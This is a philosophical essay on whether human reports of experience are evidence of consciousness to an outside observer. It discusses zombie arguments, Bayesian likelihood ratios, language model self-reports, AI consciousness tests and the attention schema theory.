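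Phlebas is right that confidence falls short of certainty, but the gap matters only to someone who wants to show that the physical facts *entail* the facts about experience. The outside observer is looking for evidence, which can be excellent without being conclusive.

A commenter called Minibear Rex argued, without invoking an all-knowing being, that other people's talk about their inner awareness is "strong Bayesian evidence" against zombies, because such talk is rather likely if they have inner awareness and rather unlikely if they don't. This talk can't be evidence against zombies in the strict sense, but it could be evidence against other ways of lacking experience.

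Another commenter suspected that this kind of reasoning is circular, because it seems to assume that creatures wouldn't talk about experience unless they had it. The argument says only that such talk would be unlikely without experience, so it isn't strictly circular. But it depends almost entirely on that low probability, which Minibear Rex supports only by saying how things seem.

### Elitzur's argument from bafflement

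The physicist Avshalom Elitzur gives a more specific reason to think that experience helps to cause some of what people say. In *Consciousness makes a difference* (2009), he distinguishes percepts, the brain's representations of what the senses take in, from qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He thinks the two aren't identical. He also thinks that every theory on which a separate consciousness has no influence on the body assumes that qualia do nothing, which he calls the "Qualia Inaction Postulate".

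Elitzur's objection is that qualia baffle people. They wonder why there is a felt redness in addition to the brain's processing of red light, and their bafflement leads them to give lectures and write books. Lectures and books are physical, so if qualia cause the bafflement, qualia have physical effects. Elitzur reluctantly concludes that interactionism is inescapable. In a note to an earlier version of the paper, he says he is "no dualist" but has found a "perverse yet very strong argument" for dualism.

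The natural reply is that the bafflement is a kind of misperception. Perhaps the brain misrepresents its own percepts as having an extra quality, and would do so whether or not there were any qualia. Elitzur devotes six of the paper's fifteen sections to arguing against this reply. Conscious Entities (2009), a blog about the philosophy of mind, disputes his apparent view that a mistaken belief in qualia would look different in the brain from a correct one. If a man believes that a coin has landed heads, his brain will be in the same state whether or not he is right. The blog suggests that Elitzur must mean something milder, that if people are deluded about qualia, some quirk in their mental make-up is responsible.

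The coin example shows that nobody can tell whether a belief is true just by examining the believer's brain, but the belief may still be evidence. If the man has looked at the coin, his belief is very good evidence of how it landed, because light from the coin helped to cause it, whereas a guess would be no evidence at all. So the observer would need to know whether humans who believe in qualia are more like the man who looked or the man who guessed.

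On the milder reading of Elitzur's argument, the observer can look for a quirk that explains the bafflement in detail. If it finds one, the bafflement is no longer much of a reason to think that qualia affect the brain. Until then, problem reports are better evidence than complaints of pain that experience has a causal role, because problem reports have no obvious use.

Elitzur acknowledges that his conclusion has a consequence for basic physics. If non-physical qualia affect which neurons fire, causal closure is false. In *On Elitzur's discussion of the impact of consciousness on the physical world*, a reply to an earlier article by Elitzur, Snyder thinks that physics already allows such effects, and uses a version of Schrödinger's cat to argue that consciousness affects quantum measurements. Few physicists accept that interpretation. Even if it is right, an influence on measurements in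 general wouldn't explain why people are puzzled by the redness of red.

### What the observer would find in the brain

If interactionism is true, experience should have detectable effects in the brain. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay considered what would happen if someone simulated a person in complete detail, using only known physics. Under interactionism, the simulation should sooner or later behave differently from the person, because it leaves out those effects. Under epiphenomenalism, it should behave as the person does. The same is true under the identity theory, the view that each experience *is* a physical process in the brain.

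An observer that can study brains closely can therefore look for places where physics doesn't account for what neurons do. A commenter on Phlebas's post imagined severed nerve endings that light up with energy from nowhere and cause people to talk about their inner lives. Finding anything like this would greatly strengthen the case for interactionism. The observer would still know the influence only by its effects, so it couldn't be sure that the influence was an experience. But it could no longer say that physics explains everything humans say about experience.

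If the observer looks carefully and finds nothing of the kind, it should become less confident that humans are conscious. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1 that humans have non-physical experiences that act on their brains (interactionism), 0.2 that they have experience of some other sort, and 0.7 that they have none. Ruling out interactionism leaves 0.2 for consciousness and 0.7 against. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a probability of about 0.22 that humans are conscious, down from 0.3.

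The identity theory avoids this risk because a pain that is a brain process can make someone say "ouch" without any gap in physics. The theory also needs no extra law to connect the pain with the process. Yudkowsky favours a similar view, on which consciousness happens within physics in a way nobody yet understands.

Even if every experience is a brain process, human reports may not be straightforward evidence of consciousness for the observer, because it may not know which brain processes are experiences. Someone who doesn't know that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain can know that Clemens is in the next room and have no idea whether Twain is in the building. Likewise, the observer could follow the whole process that leads to the words "I am conscious" without knowing that it was watching an experience.

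The identity theory doesn't guarantee that experience causes talk about experience. Suppose the observer thinks experience might be either of two physical processes. One monitors the brain's own states and passes a summary on to speech, and the other helps to regulate body temperature. Experience would have effects in either case. But if it were the temperature process, it would cause sweating, not reports of experience, and those reports would give the observer almost no evidence about whether humans had it.

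The observer has to decide how likely it is that the monitoring process is identical to experience. It faced a similar problem in the case where experience has no effects, except that there it was unsure about psychophysical laws instead of identities.

Humans usually get past this difficulty by making an assumption. One such assumption is Chalmers's principle that systems organised like human brains have experiences like human ones. *Contra-Zombies?* (2025), another LessWrong post, compares this principle to the assumption that the future will resemble the past. The principle doesn't help an observer that has no experience of its own to start from.

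Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. The identity theory is simpler than epiphenomenalism, but a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that we can't show one thing follows from another just because the world would be simpler if it did. By that reasoning, we could show that gravity produces quarks. Humans who are sure they are conscious can reasonably look for the simplest theory that includes consciousness, but the observer isn't sure that consciousness exists.

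### When the observer is unsure which theory is true

An observer that can't choose between these theories can still calculate a likelihood ratio by averaging over them. Suppose it thinks that if humans are conscious, there is a 0.2 chance that their consciousness helps to cause talk about experience, and a 0.8 chance that it is inert. If consciousness helps, the talk has a probability of 0.9. If it is inert, the talk has a probability of 0.5, which is also its probability if humans aren't conscious at all. The probability of the talk if humans are conscious is then

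$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.58 divided by 0.5, or 1.16. An observer that started with a probability of 0.3 that humans are conscious would raise it to about 0.33. The reports are therefore weak evidence of consciousness, even though the observer thinks consciousness is probably inert.

More generally, let $q$ be the chance that consciousness, if humans have it, helps to cause the talk. Let $a$ be the probability of the talk if it does, $b$ the probability if consciousness is inert, and $n$ the probability if there is no consciousness. The likelihood ratio is

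$$\frac{qa + (1-q)b}{n}$$

When $b$ and $n$ are equal, as in the example, the ratio is exactly 1 only if $q$ is 0 or $a$ also equals $n$. So if the talk is more likely when consciousness helps to cause it, the reports are exactly neutral only if the observer is *certain* that consciousness is inert. They are still close to neutral if the observer is almost certain. In the example, the ratio drops to 1.008 when $q$ is 0.01.

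It is hard to see how the observer could be that confident. The usual case for epiphenomenalism depends on causal closure and on the claim that no experience is a physical process. If the observer gave each claim an independent 90% chance of being true, it would be only 81% sure of both. It might have other reasons to think that consciousness doesn't affect the reports, such as the possibility that experience is a process that helps to regulate temperature. But to bring $q$ close to 0, it would have to rule out nearly every way that consciousness could affect them.

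The reports could also be neutral because two effects cancel out. Suppose the observer thinks that inert consciousness is more likely to accompany the kind of brain that *doesn't* produce this talk, so that $b$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 is 0.5, and the ratio is 1. If $b$ were 0.3, the ratio would be 0.84, and the reports would count slightly against consciousness. An exact balance is unlikely, but an observer with those opinions about brains could easily come close to one.

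The value of $a$ is also uncertain, because an observer that has never had an experience doesn't know what experience would make a creature do. It might expect conscious creatures to enjoy the sunshine and say nothing about it. Setting $a$ to 0.9 assumes that when consciousness affects speech, it tends to make creatures talk about consciousness. That is only a guess, though a reasonable one for creatures that can notice and describe their own states.

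The ratio depends even more on how likely the talk would be without help from consciousness. The table keeps $a$ at 0.9 and compares the example, where that probability is 0.5, with a case where it is 0.05.

| Chance that consciousness, if present, helps to cause the talk | Ratio if talk is 0.5 likely without its help | Ratio if talk is 0.05 likely without its help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 1.17 |
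| 0.2 | 1.16 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 18 |

The reports can't be strong evidence in this example if creatures without experience would often come to talk like this anyway, even for an observer that is sure consciousness would help to cause the reports. If such creatures would hardly ever come to talk like this, a 1 in 100 chance that consciousness helps to cause the reports makes them about as strong as evidence as a 1 in 5 chance did before.

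## Could speakers without experience invent such talk?

Something with no experience can produce talk about experience. An answering machine can play back a complaint about toothache, but only after someone has recorded it. The outside observer therefore needs to know how likely beings without experience would be to come up with such talk if they had nobody to copy.

### Moody's planet

Moody argues that speakers without experience couldn't invent talk of consciousness. He starts from "conscious inessentialism", the view that anything people do with conscious experience could in principle be done without it. If that is true, a planet of zombies could evolve, because natural selection acts on behaviour, not experience. He expects their mathematics and natural science to look much like the human versions.

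He thinks the zombies' philosophy would differ from ours. Suppose they wake up with apparent memories that don't fit the rest of what they remember, and call this "dreaming". Some human philosophers have suggested that a dream is nothing more than seeming to remember something on waking. The zombies would understand this, but the more common view, that people have experiences while they sleep, would mystify them.

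Moody's other example comes from the *Terminator* films, which sometimes show the world from the robot's point of view, with readouts of distance and speed at the bottom of the screen. Human audiences follow this easily because they can imagine someone inside looking at both the readouts and the world. Moody thinks zombies could not understand these scenes, or the idea that one person's red might look like another's green, because both depend on a kind of "internal seeing".

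Moody concludes that zombies who grew up among humans might become "glib" in talking about consciousness, but that a world of zombies could not originate the concepts. A lack of experience would therefore show up in a whole community's language, even if no individual's speech revealed it. Moody adds that a community that had never discussed internal seeing might still be conscious. He would become suspicious only if humans tried to explain the problem to its members and failed.

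If Moody is right, the observer has excellent evidence. Nearly every human learned to talk about experience from other humans, but humans as a species had no one to learn it from, so some of them must have invented it.

Moody doesn't draw this conclusion, and he finds it understandable that his zombie philosophers doubt whether human talk is evidence of anything. But the zombies have a good argument that humans must be different in some way, since humans came up with this talk unaided and the zombies' own civilisation, with much the same science, never did. They might not be able to say what the difference was, and they could suspect a quirk of the human brain. But a zombie who accepted Moody's claim about origination would have no reason to settle for that explanation.

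The claim needs more support than Moody gives it. He assumes that without experience there would be nothing for the concept to be about, but people often invent concepts of things that don't exist. Chemists, for example, wrote about phlogiston for most of a century. Moody could answer that they built the concept of phlogiston from ideas they already had, such as a substance that escapes from burning wood, whereas nobody could build the concept of experience from ideas about behaviour. That may be true, but it is close to the claim he was trying to prove.

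### How zombies might come to talk of seeing and dreaming

In a *Journal of Consciousness Studies* symposium on Moody's article, Flanagan and Polger (1995) argued in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* that zombies could acquire the vocabulary after all. Their zombies detect trees without experiencing them, and notice that other zombies sometimes walk into trees. They invent a warning, "Watch out!", to get the others to point their light sensors in the right direction. Later they need a word for having one's sensors pointed the right way, and they choose "seeing".

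The zombies could come to talk about dreams in a similar way. They recharge at night, and their speech centres sometimes stay active. In the morning they report what the speech centres produced, perhaps a story about meeting Jane in a tree, and call these reports "dreams". The reports might help other zombies predict what the speaker will do or judge how well the recharging went.

Flanagan and Polger think zombies could then develop philosophy. The zombies could ask whether dreams happen during the night or only on waking. A zombie who had studied her own brain states could wonder whether others were in similar states or merely behaved as if they were, and she might call this the problem of other minds. Flanagan and Polger also imagine a zombie case of swapped colours, caused by two crossed wires. Because of the first, light from grass puts the zombie into the state that makes normal zombies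 say "red". The second makes it say "green" anyway, so nobody notices.

All this is meant to show only that zombies could originate the talk without violating logic or the laws of nature. Flanagan and Polger still call that "implausible to the extreme", because nobody needs words for things that don't exist. Their example of this kind of unlikelihood is the Pope and Mother Teresa picnicking on the moon within the next month.

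That concession matters more to the observer than the rest of the paper, because the observer is interested in probabilities. If zombies are extremely unlikely to invent talk of experience, human talk of it is close to conclusive evidence that humans have experience.

However, the stories don't fit such a low estimate. Walking into trees is an everyday problem, so a word for pointing one's eyes the right way should be common among creatures that talk. The low estimate suits the philosophical talk better, but the stories are weaker there. Tracing the wiring of the zombie with two faults would reveal them and settle its puzzle, whereas many people who feel the human puzzle about swapped colours believe that tracing the wiring would *not* settle it. A brain scan could also resolve the zombie's doubt about other minds. Flanagan and Polger have given a believable origin for "I saw a tree" and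 "I had a dream", but they haven't explained the bafflement on which Elitzur based his argument.

### Dennett's zimboes

In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) accuses both sides of forgetting that zombies are supposed to behave exactly as conscious people do. If conscious people are likely to develop a vocabulary for the mind, zombies must be "exactly as likely" to develop one. Zombies will also have a counterpart of every human belief on any topic of conversation, including swapped colours, so human philosophy would puzzle them no more than it puzzles humans.

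Dennett suspects people go wrong here because they picture something too simple. He earlier introduced the "zimbo", a zombie that can represent its own internal states, including its beliefs about its other beliefs. Anything that behaves like a human must be a zimbo, since a questioner can always ask what it was like to answer the last question. Zimboes think that they are conscious and that they suffer pain, and if they are wrong, neither they nor anyone else could find out.

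He also sketches how a zimbo could come to wonder why pain has to hurt. In a simple animal, a damage sensor might just trigger withdrawal. In a creature as complicated as a human, other goals compete with the sensor's signal and can override it. This conflict leaves memories, prompts complaints and resolutions to behave differently, and gives the creature much to reflect on. Dennett's account includes no separate feeling of pain, so it applies to zimboes as well as to humans.

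Dennett suggests that anyone who claims to have found a difference between conscious beings and zombies should check that the same difference doesn't separate zimboes from simpler zombies. Moody's *Terminator* example seems to fail this test. A zombie that kept track only of its surroundings might well be unable to follow the idea of someone looking at a display, but a zimbo could follow it because it represents its own seeing as well as the things it sees.

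McCarthy (1995), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, makes a similar objection from the point of view of artificial intelligence. He holds that any robot able to behave like a human would need what Moody might call "pseudo-consciousness", which would include everything that humans can observe and report about their own consciousness. Among other things, the robot would have to keep a journal of its past beliefs and actions, observe its own goals, and remember how it arrived at each belief so that it could revise it later. McCarthy complains that Moody's zombies behave like humans on one page and express puzzlement about human consciousness on another. He says a real zombie would surely act as though it understood consciousness as well as Moody does.

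The charge of inconsistency is a little unfair, since Moody's looser definition allows for differences in behaviour and he argues that there would have to be some. McCarthy's list is still useful to the observer because it gives practical reasons for a machine to have a vocabulary for its own states, whether or not the machine feels anything. But none of those reasons would lead a robot to ask why keeping a journal feels like something.

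### What follows from the definition

Dennett is right about exact twins, but only because they are defined as behaving exactly like conscious humans, and so must talk about consciousness exactly as often. That doesn't tell us how likely *other* beings without experience are to do so. Similarly, if we call a lottery ticket a "twin" when it has the winning number, every twin is certain to win, but an ordinary ticket is no more likely to win.

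An observer that has only human books has to consider all of these beings. Suppose it thinks that if humans are conscious, they would produce this talk with probability 0.9, and it divides the possibility that they have no experience as follows.

| If humans have no experience, they are... | Weight | Probability of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| exact behavioural twins of conscious humans | 0.1 | 0.9 |
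| beings of another design that track some of their own states | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| beings that keep track of little except their surroundings | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The probability of the talk without experience is then 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.006 = 0.186, and the likelihood ratio is about 4.8. The talk is evidence for consciousness because it nearly rules out the beings in the last row, but it does nothing to rule out the exact twins, whose share of the no-experience probability rises from 10% to 48%.

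Dennett would object to putting the twins in this table. He thinks the contrast between zimboes and conscious beings is an illusion, and compares consciousness to health. A person's health can't be taken away while every bodily function stays in perfect order, because health isn't an extra part. If consciousness is like that, the twins are conscious, and talk that identifies humans as zimboes also identifies them as conscious. The observer would still need a reason to accept the comparison. It can see from the meaning of "health" that a body with every function in order is healthy, but Dennett and his opponents disagree about whether "conscious" works the same way.

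### Alexander's attempt to derive the talk

In June 2025, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described zombies that are like humans except that they have no experience and don't *automatically* report any. He tried to work out from their other abilities what they would say, rather than settle the matter by definition.

He begins with the limits on what zombies can report. People who read "Paris in the the springtime" often miss the second "the", because the part of the mind that produces speech receives a tidied-up version of the text. Zombies with human abilities would make the same mistake. An outsider could therefore distinguish a "reportable" part of a zombie's mind from an "unreportable" part without supposing that the zombie felt anything.

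Next, someone shows a zombie a rose, and the zombie says that it is red. Asked how it knows, the zombie can't describe its light receptors, because these zombies know no more than humans do and most humans have never heard of the chemicals involved. It won't say that its mouth just moved, because, like a human, it can tell a deliberate statement from a spasm. Alexander thinks it would have to say something like "my reporting mind received a packet of visual data", and add that it examined the packet and found that the rose was red.

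Alexander infers that the information in the packet comes already arranged in a two-dimensional grid. The zombie can quickly judge distances between parts of the rose, and it can sketch the flower with its petals at the right angles and the bend in its stem. The packet can't be a verbal description, because it would take a novella to put all that detail into words.

Alexander concludes that the grid must represent the colour of each point in a format that needs no further working out. A computer might store three numbers for each point, but a human shown a page of such numbers for a tenth of a second could not say what the picture was. The zombie has only human skills, yet it can recognise a real rose in that time. If asked about this, it would report that every point simply strikes it as having the right colour and that it can't analyse the matter further. Alexander asks how that differs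 from reporting "the mysterious redness of red".

But the argument assumes what it should derive when Alexander says that the format must produce "an immediate experience of color". These zombies have no experiences, so he can claim only that it produces an immediate *classification*, as when a sorting machine sends a red apple down one chute and a green apple down another. It is harder to see why a creature would report a classification as an experience than why it would report a real experience.

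The argument about numbers is also doubtful. Humans are slow to take in a page of numbers because they have to read it with their eyes, one figure at a time. A graphics chip handles millions of numbers in a fraction of a second, and a brain could use a numerical code internally just as quickly. Alexander can repair this step with his first one. If the speech-producing part receives the result "red" but not the code behind it, the speaker can't say what the result consists of, whatever the code is.

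Another difficulty for the derivation is that the zombie has a simpler answer. Asked how it knows that the rose is red, it can say "I looked". This answer doesn't mention light receptors or treat the statement as a spasm, and Flanagan and Polger have explained how zombies could get the word. Most humans would say much the same. Only someone who kept asking "but how does looking tell you?" would get as far as packets of data, so the derivation suits philosophers better than ordinary speakers.

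The largest gap in Alexander's argument is the last step, from being unable to analyse something to finding it mysterious. English speakers can tell at once that "the red big house" sounds wrong, and few can say why, but hardly anyone concludes that physics can't explain word order. Perhaps colour is different because it fills a detailed scene, while a feeling about word order comes and goes. The argument would then depend on the richness of the scene, and Alexander doesn't explain why richness would make colour seem mysterious.

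Much of the argument holds despite these objections. A speaker that could report all of its own processing would need to monitor all of it, including the monitoring, so any practical speaker will recognise some things without being able to say how. The observer should therefore expect beings without experience to say that they can't describe red to a blind person, but it has less reason to expect them to say that red can't be physical.

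How far this weakens the evidence depends on what the observer already believed. The observer in the earlier example gave consciousness a 0.2 chance of helping to cause the talk. Its likelihood ratio was 4.4 if the talk was very unlikely without that help, and 1.16 if the talk was as likely as not without it. A complete derivation could move the observer most of the way from 4.4 to 1.16, while one that doesn't explain the bafflement should move it less.

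Alexander says he isn't sure which way to update. His conclusion helps epiphenomenalists because it shows how people could claim to have experiences that have no effect on what they say, but it doesn't remove the coincidence that Yudkowsky objected to. He suggests that the argument may help illusionism most, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. He then objects that this fails to explain why humans so obviously do experience things, an objection the outside observer can't make.

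### Speakers that have read human books

Thought experiments are a poor way to estimate how often something would happen, so it makes sense to look for actual speakers without experience. Language models seem promising because they can write about their inner lives as fluently as most people, but they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about inner lives. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) points out that a model may say it is in pain only because humans say such things, or because its trainers rewarded or discouraged certain answers.

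Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where such statements come from. She compared about 90,000 continuations written by two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, at 66 points during their initial training and at three later stages of OLMo 2's training. She also searched the models' training texts. The standard denial, in which a model says that as an AI it has no feelings, was almost absent from the huge body of text used first but common in the much smaller set of example conversations used later. Training on these examples made the models answer as an AI by default, and a further stage, which rewards preferred answers, suppressed claims to have a mind. After all this training, the models' reports still varied with the framing of the question but not with their internal states.

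Such a model's denials of consciousness are therefore no more original than its claims. An observer learns almost nothing from either about whether beings without experience would invent talk of consciousness.

The book *AI and Consciousness* explains why copying matters with the example of viceroy butterflies, whose wings look like those of the toxic monarch. Predators avoid both. Once you know that the viceroy's pattern exists because it resembles the monarch's, you can't infer from the pattern that the viceroy is toxic. It may be, but you would need other evidence. The book applies the same reasoning to language models trained to produce humanlike text, but allows that ordinary humans, and presumably visiting aliens, are not mimics.

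Mimicry needs a model, and as far as anyone knows there was no earlier species for humans to mimic, so the outside observer can set aside one easy explanation of how humans could talk about consciousness without having experience. But the comparison with butterflies assumes we already know that monarchs are toxic. The observer doesn't know whether humans have experience, just as a bird that has never eaten a monarch doesn't know whether its wing pattern indicates poison.

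### A program that answers a question about qualia

A programmer can avoid copying by building a machine from specified parts. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a program that Buck Shlegeris wrote for this purpose. The program carries out some of the processes that Chalmers and others have suggested could make a system seem to itself to be conscious. Muehlhauser wanted to answer the complaint that such theories are too vague to explain the particular judgements people make about experience.

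The program answers questions by reasoning from what it has been given. The sample output that Shlegeris published includes the answer that 2 + 2 is 4. When asked whether two agents, Bob and Jane, have the same qualia for every colour, the program answers that "both that statement and its negation are possible."

The program's answer is roughly what a human says on first hearing about swapped colours, and few people would suspect such a small program of having experiences. It shows that a simple mechanism can treat the question as open. But the program did not come up with the question, which already contains the word "qualia". Moody could say that the program is like a zombie who grew up among humans, except that it learned from only one person.

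### Withholding the talk

A better test of Moody's claim would keep human talk of consciousness away from a machine and see whether it started talking that way on its own. Victor Argonov proposed such a test in 2014. His machine would have no built-in philosophical knowledge about consciousness, would take part in no philosophical discussions while it learned, and would contain no models of other creatures from which it might pick up the idea. If it still produced judgements about the puzzling features of experience, Argonov would count it as conscious, but a failure to produce them would not settle whether it was conscious.

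Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner's AI Consciousness Test is better known. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe it in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, the developers keep the machine in a "box" with no internet access and little information about consciousness or neuroscience. They question it through a chat terminal about topics that humans find easy to grasp, such as life after death or two people swapping bodies. One sample question is whether the machine could survive the permanent deletion of its program. If it handles these topics as readily as humans do, the best explanation is supposed to be that it is familiar with experience from its own case. Failing would not show that it lacked experience, since human infants would fail too.

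The machine has to know enough to understand the questions but not enough to fake the answers. It needs some idea of survival and a vocabulary that includes words such as "sad". Udell and Schwitzgebel call this level of knowledge an "epistemic sweet spot". A machine at that level could discuss a film in which two people swap jobs, but it would struggle to discuss one in which they swap bodies unless it was conscious.

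It may be impossible to give a machine enough language to discuss consciousness without also exposing it to what humans have said about it. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) warns that a machine might not acquire a rich enough vocabulary without the science, philosophy and literature that discuss consciousness. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) considers WikiBERT, a language model trained mainly on Wikipedia, and concludes that removing mentions of consciousness from a model's training text wouldn't be enough. Words such as "thinking", "understanding" and "perception" carry some of the same information. Few novels, if any, avoid all these words, and a machine trained only on texts that do, such as timetables, probably couldn't discuss ideas like body swapping.

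### Agents that start without a language

Other researchers start with no human text. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, took Moody's argument as their starting point and trained pairs of small neural networks to play a cooperative game. Each agent received a private number, 0, 1 or 2, which it could see only at the start of a ten-step round. To score, it had to act correctly on both its own number and its partner's. At each step, an agent could send its partner one of six meaningless signals or stay silent.

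The agents learned to tell each other their numbers. They acted correctly on their partner's number 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time, the chance rate, without them. No two of the ten pairs settled on the same code, so the task didn't determine what each signal meant. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, the messages barely helped on average and often made performance worse.

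In another part of the experiment, each agent also received an echo of its own last message, which was sometimes replaced by a random signal. Speaking carried a small penalty, so the agents were usually better off silent. When the experimenters forced the echo to differ from what the agent had sent, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. In a control version, the echo line carried a message that the same agent had sent in a different round. Those agents learned to ignore it, and a mismatch had essentially no effect. The agents therefore responded to a mismatch only when the echo normally carried their own latest message.

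Wu and Xiao found that the networks kept a record of the message they had chosen to send, even when a different one went out. An agent could compare this record with the echo and detect the error. The designers supplied the echo but did not build the record or the comparison into the networks.

These results support Flanagan and Polger on ordinary reports. Agents that had never seen a human sentence began to signal their own states because their partners needed that information. The experiment has no bearing on problem reports, because an agent with six signals can send its number but can't express puzzlement about why having a number feels like anything.

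### Who would believe the result?

Suppose a boxed machine passed Schneider and Turner's test and began, unprompted, to ask whether other machines saw the same blue. Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that this would convince hardly anyone who had wanted the test, and they call this the "audience problem". People want such a test because they worry that a machine could talk convincingly about consciousness while having the wrong kind of internal workings. But some mechanism will explain how the machine passed. It might have associated deletion with not surviving, not surviving with death, and death with sadness, and then replied that it would be sad to be deleted. Anyone who doubted before the test that the mechanism could support experience should still doubt it afterwards.

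A mechanical explanation can be compatible with an explanation in terms of consciousness. Neuroscientists may one day explain everything humans say about pain, and the processes they describe may be the ones that produce the pain. In the machine's case, the sceptic doesn't know whether the two explanations are compatible. According to an article in Nautilus, the test appeals only to people sceptical enough to doubt that the machine is conscious but "credulous enough to be convinced" by what it says about ghosts and souls.

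The outside observer wants to use the machine to measure how likely talk of consciousness is without experience, but this works only if the machine has no experience. If the observer doesn't know whether the machine has experience, its passing the test could mean either that it is conscious or that things without consciousness easily produce such talk.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two observers consider two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, such talk comes easily without experience, and a machine that isn't conscious would pass the test with probability 0.5. In the second, such talk hardly ever comes without experience, and such a machine would pass with probability 0.01. Both observers think a conscious machine would pass with probability 0.5. They differ only in how likely they think it is, before the test, that this machine is conscious, and they treat that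 as independent of which hypothesis is true. The table gives their opinions after the machine passes.

| | Started at 1% that the machine is conscious | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the machine is conscious | 2% | 66% |
| Probability that such talk comes easily without experience | 97% | 66% |

The doubtful observer learns almost nothing about the machine. It becomes nearly certain that beings without experience can easily invent such talk, so it has less reason to treat human reports as evidence of experience. Schneider and Turner's result would then count against relying on human reports, even though their test depends on the idea that such talk reveals experience.

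A failure is easier to interpret, at least for an observer that already doubts the machine is conscious. That observer's probability that such talk comes easily without experience falls from 50% to 34%. The other observer's falls only to 40%, because a conscious machine might fail as well. But both figures hold only if the machine had the vocabulary to pass, and a machine can fail just because its makers withheld too much from it.

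The observer might not need a machine to test this, since it has no experience itself. If it belongs to a civilisation with a long philosophical tradition, and nobody there wrote about the redness of red before meeting humans, then speakers without experience have failed to invent such talk. The observer has to know that these speakers lack experience, which isn't guaranteed. Flanagan and Polger's zombies, for example, call themselves conscious and would never discover that they weren't. But an observer that has studied human descriptions of experience, and finds nothing in its own case that it would have described that way, has some reason to treat its civilisation's silence as evidence that speakers without experience wouldn't invent such talk.

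That result would be about minds like the observer's, though. According to Alexander, people find colour impossible to analyse because the processes behind their speech have access to the result of visual processing but not to the steps that produced it. A species that could inspect every step of its own colour vision would not have this difficulty, and might never have written about the redness of red even if it had been conscious. The observer would have to find out what makes human brains produce such talk before it could know whether its own civilisation's silence came from a lack of experience or from better access to its own workings.

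## If the reports can be explained without consciousness

An observer that traced human reports of experience back through the brain would find the process that produces them. If the same process could run in a creature that felt nothing, the reports would seem to lose their value as evidence. Philosophers usually discuss this as a threat to what humans believe about themselves. It matters even more to the observer, because the reports are its only evidence.

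### The meta-problem

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. The *meta-problem*, which Chalmers named in 2018, is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Saying that there is a hard problem (a "problem report") is behaviour, so he expects scientists to explain it as they explain other behaviour, by finding the mechanism responsible.

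Chalmers excludes the explanation that people say consciousness is puzzling because it is, and they have noticed. That may be true, but it assumes that people are conscious. He asks instead for an explanation in *topic-neutral* terms, which can mention neurons, computations or what the brain represents, but not consciousness or anything equivalent, such as qualia. It should explain why people think they have some X that they know about in a special way and that physics can't account for, without settling what X is. The outside observer needs this kind of explanation too, because it doesn't know whether people are conscious.

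Many proposals start from the fact that people can't observe the workings of their own brains. In 1968 David Armstrong compared this to an illusion in which a sheet hides a woman's head and she appears to have none. The audience doesn't see a head and mistakes this for seeing that there is no head. Armstrong thought that people similarly fail to notice that an experience is a brain process, and come to believe they notice that it isn't one. Chalmers answers that people don't usually make this kind of mistake. For example, nobody thinks a woman is headless when a tall man blocks the view of her head.

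Chalmers also compares experiences with beliefs. People can know that they believe Paris is in France without observing any neurons, yet few are baffled by having that belief. A good explanation of why people find pain mysterious shouldn't imply that they would be equally puzzled by their beliefs. The outside observer can use this test without knowing whether pains or beliefs involve any experience, because it concerns only what people say.

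### A model of attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks people claim to be aware of things because their brains contain a simplified model of attention. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe attention as a competition among signals in the brain for limited resources, in which the winners have more influence on memory and behaviour. Engineers know that a complicated system is easier to control with a simple model of it. The brain already uses such a model, the body schema, to track where the limbs are. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain has a similar model, the attention schema, to help it direct attention.

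In their example, someone attends to an apple. If the brain had information only about the apple, it could report that the apple was round and red. The brain they describe also has information about the person and about the person's attention to the apple, and by combining all this it can report "I am aware of the apple". The attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, because the brain doesn't need them to direct its attention. It describes attention as something that can take mental possession of an apple but has no physical workings. A brain with no other information about its attention would conclude that it had a non-physical awareness.

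The theory predicts that people can attend to things without being aware of them, but will control their attention less well when they do. Graziano and Webb review experiments in which people's attention did not match their reported awareness, and at least some of these found the expected loss of control. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of many such theories, describes a related claim by Graziano and Sabine Kastner that people use the same brain machinery to work out what they themselves are aware of and what others are aware of. Their evidence included out-of-body experiences and neglect, a condition in which patients lose awareness of one side of space.

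Graziano's laboratory has also found signs that people have an inaccurate physical picture of attention. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* describes an experiment in which people seemed to treat another person's gaze as a force acting on an unstable object. We might expect this if the brain models attention as a sort of fluid that flows out of the eyes.

More recent work has tested attention schemas in artificial networks. An earlier study had found that simulated agents needed an attention schema to track and catch a ball in noisy surroundings. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) extended this finding and showed that designers don't have to hard-wire the schema. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to classify pictures, for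 example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Some of the networks also learned to predict their own attention. The researchers then gave networks records of another network's attention and trained them to tell genuine records from scrambled ones. Networks with an attention schema were better at this, and other networks could judge their attention more easily. They also did better when two networks had to paint a scene together, and the added complexity of the schema didn't explain the improvement.

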